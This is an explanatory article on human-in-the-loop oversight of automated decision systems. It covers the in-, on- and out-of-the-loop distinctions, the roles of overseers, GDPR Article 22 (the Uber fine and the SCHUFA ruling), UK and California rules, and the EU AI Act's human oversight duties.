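# Ethical and legal responsibility in human-in-the-loop AI systems

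## What a human in the loop is and what the person is there to do

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated system's output takes effect. Engineers had the idea before AI researchers did. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) begins its history with "supervisory control", Sheridan's term for a computer running a process by itself while operators occasionally reprogramme it and continuously receive information from it. Lawmakers have since adopted the human in the loop as a safeguard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty United States government policies that require a person to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. People disagree about when that person has a real role, and about who is responsible when the decision harms someone.

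Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. The system processes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and recommends refusing the loan. A bank employee must confirm or reject the recommendation before the bank gives the applicant a decision. The employee is the overseer, the person who reviews, approves, monitors or can override the AI system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and here it also employs the overseer. The software company that built the system and put it on the market is the developer, which the EU AI Act (the European Union's 2024 law on AI) calls the "provider". A bank that writes its own software is both developer and deployer.

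### In, on and out of the loop

The bank employee is in the loop because no refusal goes out until the employee clicks to approve it. If the bank changes a setting so that refusals go out at the end of each day unless the employee stops them, the employee is on the loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the employee can no longer see or stop the refusals, humans are out of the loop.

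*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. The first is a gate, without which no decision is made, and the second is a switch, which can redirect a process that would otherwise run to its end. The easiest test is what happens when the employee goes home ill. With a person in the loop, no applicant is refused that day, whereas with a person on the loop, every applicant the system marked for refusal is refused.

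Older ways of describing automation tend to hide the difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto. On one influential scale, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a computer at level six gives the human a limited time to veto. The levels are adjacent, but human silence blocks the action at level five and allows it at level six. According to Baum and Laux, a person who watches and deliberately does nothing makes no causal difference to that particular output if the process requires no sign-off, though they might have stopped a worse one. Where a sign-off is required, the output cannot proceed without it, however routine it has become.

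The same person can also have different roles for different decisions in one system. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm each lane change that an automated car proposes (in the loop) and can override the car's choice of route (on the loop). The car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to step in, although the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. So asking whether a system has a human in the loop makes little sense without naming the decision.

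The three-way vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that select targets and fire while an operator can override them (on the loop), and those that do so with no human input (out of the loop). The organisation also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the human had so little chance to supervise it that they were in effect out of the loop. In its view, no fully autonomous weapon existed in 2012. It classed C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as automatic, but it reported doubts about the human supervision, since the operator has only about half a second to override the gun.

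People define "human in the loop" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Crootof and her co-authors use the term for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including many people whom others would place on the loop. They deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because the law regularly puts people in these positions without making sure that they can do what they are there to do.

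### How much the person can change

People in the loop can differ greatly in how much they influence the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements by that influence. It uses computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to treat the person as an outside source that the machine queries. The sorting depends on whether the machine ever sends the person a "real" question, meaning one where different answers lead to different possible outputs. Permission to halt everything does not count as a real question.

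In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions and can only let the process run or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person answers exactly one question, at the end, and that answer is the output. In an involved interaction, the person answers several questions, perhaps with no fixed limit, and the answers guide what the machine does next.

A route planner illustrates the three kinds of interaction. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the machine returns one route, which the driver can accept or reject. In an endpoint action, the machine offers several routes, such as the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and one that regularly passes fuel stations, and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver might begin by typing "I want to visit my sibling". The machine asks when, does some computation, and asks when the driver has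 to arrive, then what the driver needs to bring and whether anyone else is coming. Later questions depend on earlier answers. The machine may end by suggesting the train, or another day closer to the sibling's birthday.

Under this scheme, the bank employee's role depends on what the "reject" button does. If rejecting a refusal only halts it and leaves the application in a queue, the employee is doing trivial monitoring. If rejecting it grants the loan, the employee makes a single choice between two outcomes, which is an endpoint action. The screen may look identical in both cases. An involved interaction would need different software, which might ask the employee whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, or what information could stand in for a missing credit history. Chiodo and colleagues use both questions in their own credit example.

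The two classifications differ on people who can only say yes or no. Baum and Laux place a person in the loop if their yes-or-no sign-off is compulsory, since nothing happens without it. Chiodo and colleagues match trivial monitoring, where the person also has only those two options, with being on the loop. They differ mostly because Baum and Laux look at whether the process needs the person, while Chiodo and colleagues look at whether the person can shape the result. An employee can be necessary to a process but have very little influence over it.

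The number of questions is not a reliable guide either, because a machine could ask a person many things and then not use the answers, or ask things it could have worked out itself. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but only the twenty questions are useful to a person. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice a fault before the output is final, though they accept that it also makes a bad result harder to trace to any one input. Their argument is theoretical, and they ran no trial comparing the three arrangements.

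### The jobs people give to the overseer

A person in the loop can have real choices to make and still not know what those choices are supposed to achieve. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers seldom specify the person's purpose. They distinguish nine roles, and one person may hold more than one.

The person's most obvious job is to correct the system's errors. Sometimes the system gets the facts wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. The output can also be right on average but wrong for the individual, as when a medical risk score assumes that a blood transfusion is possible but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness.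 Or it may reproduce a bias that society rejects. Experiments are needed to establish how often people catch these problems. A related job is to take over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when an autopilot fails.

Another job is to give reasons. Some systems produce outputs that even their designers cannot explain, but the bank employee can tell the applicant why the bank refused. This explanation is useful only if the employee understands the recommendation; otherwise the employee is making up a reason afterwards. Even a made-up explanation may still reassure people. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whose work Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved in them.

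The job of protecting dignity is harder to define, and people disagree about whether it exists. The strong argument for it is that a machine that decides something important about a person treats that person as an object, and that the mere presence of a human decision-maker restores respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". A weaker argument, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that respect comes from what the human does, such as taking account of individual circumstances or hearing an objection. The strong argument implies that the bank should keep its employee even if the employee makes decisions slightly less accurate, while the weaker one implies that an employee who clicks without reading does not protect anyone's dignity.

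An organisation may also put a person in the loop so that someone is answerable for the result. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues suspect Tesla of something similar. The American road safety regulator found sixteen crashes in which the company's Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, which left a human formally driving.

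A person can be in the loop simply to slow a process down. Requiring a person to approve every trade, for example, would reduce the advantage of high-frequency trading algorithms even if the person never rejected one. Sometimes the overseer is there mainly to make the process look legitimate, by showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues call this a "stand-in" role and suspect that many humans in the loop now fill it. They also list people who are in the loop to keep their jobs and people who act as the interface between the public and the machine.

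A person who suits one of these jobs may be useless for another. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into how the system reached its output but doesn't need the power to change it. A liability sponge only needs to be present. At the bank, a branch employee who has met the applicant may be good at explaining decisions and treating people decently, but have no idea that the system mishandles the incomes of the self-employed. An analyst at head office could spot that pattern across thousands of files but never meets an applicant. The bank can't judge whether either is a good overseer until it has decided what it wants an overseer to do.

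The roles given to a person in the loop can conflict, and one can conceal another. A bank that accepts more errors for the sake of dignity is at least open about the trade-off. It is worse when a profession that wants to protect its jobs argues that people are needed to catch mistakes, because people then stop considering better software as an alternative. A vague role also makes it impossible to judge the person's performance. An employee who confirms nearly every recommendation may be failing to catch errors or may be working with a very accurate system, but in both cases satisfies a rule that only requires a person to slow the process down.

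### Responsible, liable, accountable

One job of a human in the loop is to bear responsibility, which Crootof and colleagues describe as being "legally liable, morally responsible, or otherwise accountable". These three conditions are separate. A person is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it. A person or an organisation is legally liable if the law can make them pay compensation or bear some other penalty. A person is accountable if they have a duty to explain a decision and answer for it to somebody who is entitled to ask. A bank may be liable for refusing an application even if nobody who works there deserves blame. An employee who confirms a refusal knowing it is wrong deserves blame even if no court ever hears of it. A manager may have to explain a decision to a regulator even if only the employee has opened the file.

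Liability comes in several forms. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, as with defective products. Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. It depends on a wrong by a member of staff, so it does not help an applicant harmed by the software alone when the employee acted reasonably.

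*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties for which an operator answers to others, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual influence on the outcome. The model quantifies that influence. When the person and the machine have similar preferences about outcomes, the person's share depends mainly on how capable each of them is, so a highly capable machine leaves the person little to add. For some systems, if one ignores timing, the person's share is the same whether they are in the loop or on it. These findings come from a mathematical model, not a study of bank staff, but they show how an employee's duties can stay the same while each improvement in the software reduces the employee's influence on the result.

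A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, asked whether the mere presence of a human implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The bank's applicant could ask the same. If the bank replies that a human is always in the loop, the applicant learns that an employee clicked a button before the letter went out, but not whether that employee made the decision or the developer and the bank had in effect already made it. The applicant also doesn't learn which of them is accountable for it.

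## When a decision counts as made by a human

A loan applicant in the European Union has more rights against a bank when software alone refuses the loan than when an employee does. This is because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or a similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan.

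An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, to put their own case and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

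In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the "right not to be subject" in Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody has invoked the right. The wording had left room to argue that an organisation only had to stop if somebody objected.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the bank doesn't need any of the exceptions, and Article 22 no longer obliges it to offer a human review or a chance to contest the decision. The GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic of solely automated decisions no longer applies either. Under the rest of the GDPR, the bank must still have a lawful reason to use the data and must keep it accurate, but the applicant loses the rights that bear most directly on the refusal. The bank therefore benefits greatly from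 having an employee spend a few seconds on each file, provided that this counts as taking a real part in the decision.

### No human at all: the Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. According to the AP, no human was involved in the process. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published that October, covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and the drivers lost their income from the platform while the accounts were off. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

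The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case because it began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in making them. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The effect was significant because drivers with blocked accounts can't take rides or earn anything.

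Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling (2026) reports that Uber said its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated an account for suspected fraud without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

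Uber's denial about permanent deactivations is a dispute of fact, which the appeal may settle. Its point about fraud is weaker, because a human who reviews the permanent decision has no part in the earlier temporary suspension. Even if the driver can dispute the suspension afterwards, a machine still stopped their income. Uber could argue that a short suspension isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but that is hard to argue when the driver lives on the fares.

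The amount of the fine may not be upheld either. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 46 per cent of the legal maximum, which is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It also cites an analysis that found companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

### The token reviewer

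If Uber had hired a clerk to confirm each deactivation, the same drivers would have lost the same income for the same reasons, but on a literal reading of "solely", Article 22 would not have applied. Paying the clerk would cost less than obtaining valid consent from every driver or proving that automation is necessary. Crootof and colleagues call such people stand-ins, and Article 22 gives companies a legal reason to hire them.

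Under guidelines that European regulators endorsed in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) added in a March 2025 draft that reviewers must use their authority to overrule the algorithm when warranted.

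Guidelines of this kind don't bind courts, but at least one court has reached a similar result. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's argument that its dismissals of several drivers for alleged fraud weren't solely automated, because a specialist team had looked at the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the team's involvement was little more than symbolic. This case is more relevant to the clerk than the 2026 fine is, because the AP found no human involvement in that case and so didn't have to decide how much would have been enough.

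It is harder still to find out whether a human made a particular decision. The letter or notification that an applicant or driver receives looks the same whether a person studied the file for ten minutes or clicked through it. An organisation can therefore avoid the duties in Article 22 by claiming that a human reviews its decisions, until someone investigates. Many people would also not know to ask. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention.

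### SCHUFA and the person who comes after the score

A person may also do real work at the end of a process whose result another company's software has already determined. The Court of Justice dealt with this in SCHUFA (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data and statistical methods to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and supplies the estimate to lenders as a score. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a person the Court calls OQ, a lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and to delete any that OQ believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

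After the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act on OQ's complaint against SCHUFA, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. It was concerned that SCHUFA could say it only calculated the score, while the lender could say a human made the decision.

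The Court asked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody seriously disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling.

The effect on OQ was hard to establish because SCHUFA doesn't grant or refuse loans. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score itself therefore significantly affected the applicant. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

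The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to meet the conditions in Article 22. OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, because that right covers automated decisions and SCHUFA would not have made one. The lender might have owed OQ an explanation, but it generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful. A credit agency can still rely on one of the exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation, noting that the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it.

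Human review by the lender no longer protects the agency that produced the score. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, the agency has already made a solely automated decision, even if the lender's employee reads every file. Whether the lender has made one too depends on what the employee does. A single refused loan can therefore involve an automated decision by the agency and a human decision by the lender, and different duties apply to each decision.

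The Court did not define "strongly". Refusing almost all applicants with low scores is enough, but the ruling leaves unclear whether refusing two thirds of them would be. Agreement between the lender and the score is also imperfect evidence of reliance, because a careful employee who checks an accurate score against other evidence will usually agree with it, and so will an employee who checks nothing. It would be better to look at what the lender decides when the score conflicts with the other evidence in the file.

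The test also makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. The same score could be a decision for one lender and only a piece of information for another. An agency might protect itself by barring lenders in its contracts from relying too heavily on the score, but the applicant would have no way to check whether lenders comply.

If the bank in the loan example buys its scores from an agency, the SCHUFA ruling applies to the agency as it did to SCHUFA itself. If the bank calculates the score itself, the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller, because one organisation holds both the scoring method and the applicant's file. The Court's reasoning still seems to apply, though, because a score that in practice settles the outcome looks like the decision, whoever calculates it.

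Authorities and courts have since issued several more decisions on credit scoring. PPC Land reports that an Austrian ruling in September 2025 found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and that two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

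### The United Kingdom's definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change isn't retroactive and turns a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system built on safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*.

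Article 22A contains the definitions. Article 22B restricts decisions that use special category data (sensitive data such as health records). An organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a legal basis for the decision. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers adjust parts of the scheme by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

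A British bank can let software refuse ordinary loan applications without human involvement, as long as it provides the required safeguards. A token reviewer is therefore less useful to the bank, which no longer needs one to avoid a ban. But the bank can still avoid the safeguards by showing meaningful human involvement, so it still has a reason to exaggerate what its employee does.

The definition of that involvement now carries most of the weight. A decision is solely automated, according to the British law, if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives five criteria for involvement that counts. The person should:

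- review the decision at a point when the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the ICO expects the person to meet the criteria for every decision about an individual. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, since a bank that carefully examines one refusal in twenty has still made the other nineteen automatically. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did.

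A decision counts as made by a human only if a person acts before the organisation applies it and while it can still be changed. Building the system doesn't count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular applicant, and neither does typing in the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO classes this as lacking meaningful human involvement. The later review may be a good safeguard, but it doesn't change how the bank made the decision.

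The ICO's example of meaningful human involvement is a warning for lateness. An employer's clocking-in system flags that a worker has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager acts before the warning goes out and can presumably withhold it, so the example meets the requirements of timing and authority.

The ICO's example is less convincing on what the manager knows. The manager reviews the clocking-in data, but the ICO does not mention asking the worker anything. If the clock was wrong, or the worker's supervisor had agreed to a later start, the data may show only the lateness. A manager who checks that the count has reached the limit and signs the warning has considered the factors behind the flag, but could still miss the clock error or the agreement. The criterion refers to the data on which the decision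 was based, so it offers weak protection when the problem is something the data leaves out.

The example may also be easy because the system may not be making a decision. Elsewhere in the draft, the ICO says this may be so when a system only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. "Warn anyone who is late five times" looks like such a rule. An employer could then argue that no manager needs to be involved, because a human made the decision when setting the limit. A platform that cuts off drivers below a fixed rating might argue the same, although a rating, unlike a card type, is an evaluation of the driver.

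The loan case is harder than the warning case. Suppose a bank employee must confirm each recommended refusal before the letter goes out, and has forty files an hour. The timing is right, since the applicant has not yet received a decision. Influence again depends on whether rejecting the recommendation grants the loan or only returns the file to a queue. Authority depends on the bank's actual policy. An employee who must justify disagreements to a manager, but not agreements, has less discretion than the software appears to give.

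The employee most likely lacks the training and data for a meaningful review. At forty files an hour, the employee has ninety seconds for each, which is not long to weigh income, debts and repayment history. An employee who doesn't know that the system misreads the incomes of the self-employed has no reason to check their applications more closely. The ICO also tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge. If the bank's model becomes more complicated, the bank has to do more to keep the employee's review meaningful.

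Whether an employee is in the loop or on the loop doesn't determine whether a human made the decision either. If refusals go out automatically at the end of the day, an employee who opens and considers every file beforehand might meet all five criteria even though no approval is required, while an employee whose approval is required can fail most of them.

According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the ICO's research on recruitment found that many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates. Several didn't know, or didn't acknowledge, that their decisions were solely automated. The article also notes that buying a tool from another company doesn't transfer the employer's duty to the seller.

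EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the ICO's draft addresses "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. The complaint is partly about the statute, because Parliament chose a threshold that triggers either all the safeguards or none. If a recruiter properly reviews a computer's ranking and then rejects a candidate, the candidate gets none of the safeguards in Article 22C, however much the ranking influenced the recruiter.

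It isn't clear how much SCHUFA will matter in Britain, because British courts may take account of EU rulings made after 2020 but don't have to follow them. However, the ICO interprets "decision" broadly, to include a conclusion reached by analysis that may influence what somebody does, which seems to describe a credit score.

The criteria are still a draft. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and its *Technology* schedule gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* (2026), a statutory code, which courts must take into account, should follow in 2027, and separate guidance on AI agents is due that spring.

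### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. A business that uses such technology must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out.

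Technology "substantially replaces" a human if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The California rules look much like the ICO's list, but their duty to consider other relevant information is more demanding than the ICO's criterion on data. A Californian recruiter who rejects candidates because a tool ranked them low must do more than check the ranking against the data that produced it. If a candidate's covering letter explains a gap in employment, the recruiter has to consider the letter. The California rules require less expertise, since the recruiter only has to know how to interpret and use the ranking, while the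 ICO also expects an understanding of the system's logic, limits and risks.

California's regulator also considered a rule close to SCHUFA but dropped it in 2025. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. Under the final rules, a recruiter can rely heavily on a score without the decision being covered, as long as the recruiter does the required review. The loan applicant may get little help from California in any case, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

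### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them, which would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A separate Omnibus deals with the AI Act, whose oversight duties apply alongside the GDPR.

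The most important change is to the contract exception. At present, automation must be "necessary" for the contract. Regulators have read this strictly, so automation isn't necessary if the bank could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method, such as having staff assess applications. Under the Commission's text, a bank could automate loan decisions even if it could easily employ people to make them, and it would owe the applicant a human review only on request.

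PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's case would have been different under this text. It might have been, but Uber would still have had to show that cutting drivers off automatically was necessary for its contracts with them, and to offer them a human review. The change would not affect the finding that Uber told drivers too little.

The argument for the proposal is similar to the one for the British reform. If the law lets an organisation automate openly, it has less reason to employ someone just to click. The argument against it is that the strict reading of "necessary" is one of the few rules that require an organisation to involve a person before harm occurs. A review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it and have time to do so, and a driver gets it only after the income has stopped.

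Member states' governments resisted the change, and the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, removed it from a compromise text early in 2026. The Council agreed its position on the data protection, privacy and cyber reporting parts of the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own position, and the two institutions must then settle on a common text. Until they do, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

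## What effective human oversight requires under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the system itself, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in a particular decision. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, whether a human or the software makes the final decision. Most of these duties don't apply until December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

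### What the developer must build in

Article 14 is aimed mainly at developers. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that, while in use, they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy of the amended law).

This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It is aimed especially at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. A developer therefore can't sell a bank an inaccurate scoring system and leave the bank's staff to catch the mistakes.

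Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The developer can build them into the product, for example with a screen that prevents an employee from refusing an application until they have opened the applicant's file. The developer can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having trained staff review applications from self-employed people.

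Article 14 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. If a loan model makes errors about the incomes of self-employed people, the developer has to make that limitation clear.

The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This requirement is weak because an employee can understand automation bias and still approve every output.

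The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 is useless to an employee who doesn't know whether it is a probability of repayment or a ranking against other applicants. The overseer must also be free, in any particular case, to ignore, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. Finally, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Loan software is easy to stop safely because the applications can wait, but a car on a motorway is much harder, since stopping suddenly may be the most dangerous option.

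Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the identification of people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requires a human in the loop, whereas the rest of Article 14 also allows a human on the loop. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These exceptions cover many of the bodies most likely to use the technology.

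### What the deployer must do

A system that people can oversee still needs competent people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that gives the job to a new employee who can't overrule the software without a manager's permission would struggle to meet the second requirement.

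The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them.

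Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff when carrying out the developer's oversight measures. It doesn't limit how many files one overseer may handle or set a minimum time for each. The bank employee's workload of forty files an hour may therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on what "necessary support" turns out to mean.

When police use biometric identification on recorded footage, Article 26 also bars them from basing any decision with an adverse legal effect "solely" on the system's output. "Solely" creates the same difficulty here as in the GDPR, since an officer could simply sign off on the match.

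### Why a system can pass one law and fail the other

Suppose the bank buys a well-made scoring system. The developer explains which applicants the model tends to score inaccurately, the screen shows the main reasons for each score, and a trained analyst can reverse any refusal or stop the system. The analyst monitors the overall pattern of refusals and opens one file in twenty. The remaining refusals go out automatically at the end of the day.

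The system probably meets Article 14, because a person can understand it, monitor it and step in. The bank has a good case under Article 26 too, although a regulator might argue that one analyst isn't enough for the risks involved. But the refusals the analyst never opened are still solely automated decisions, so the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the bank switches to a system whose developer doesn't disclose its limits and whose scores come without explanation. The employees don't trust it, so they assess every application themselves from payslips and repayment records and give the score little weight. Humans now make the decisions, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The system still fails Article 14 because nobody can understand its limits or interpret its output, even though careful employees have protected the applicants from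 it.

Developers might also add a token reviewer to try to avoid the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on these exemptions make clear that adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a system if the reviewer can't actually overturn its output.

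### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The Act doesn't define "effectively", and the five abilities in Article 14 don't amount to a definition. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions that an overseer must meet together to do so.

- **Power to intervene.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is the right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.
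- **Understanding.** The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
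- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and marks down high-ranked applicants of colour fails this condition.

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, understanding and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. A racist admissions officer who meets the first three conditions is fully responsible for the resulting harm but fails as a safeguard because the officer's intentions are wrong.

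Most of Article 14 fits this scheme. Overriding and stopping the system correspond to power and self-control, while knowing its limits and interpreting its output correspond to understanding. Intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act, which regulates conduct rather than motives. Article 14 also leaves a gap in what the overseer has to know, because it mentions the system's output but not its input. An employee could interpret a credit score correctly and never notice that someone had typed the applicant's income with a digit missing.

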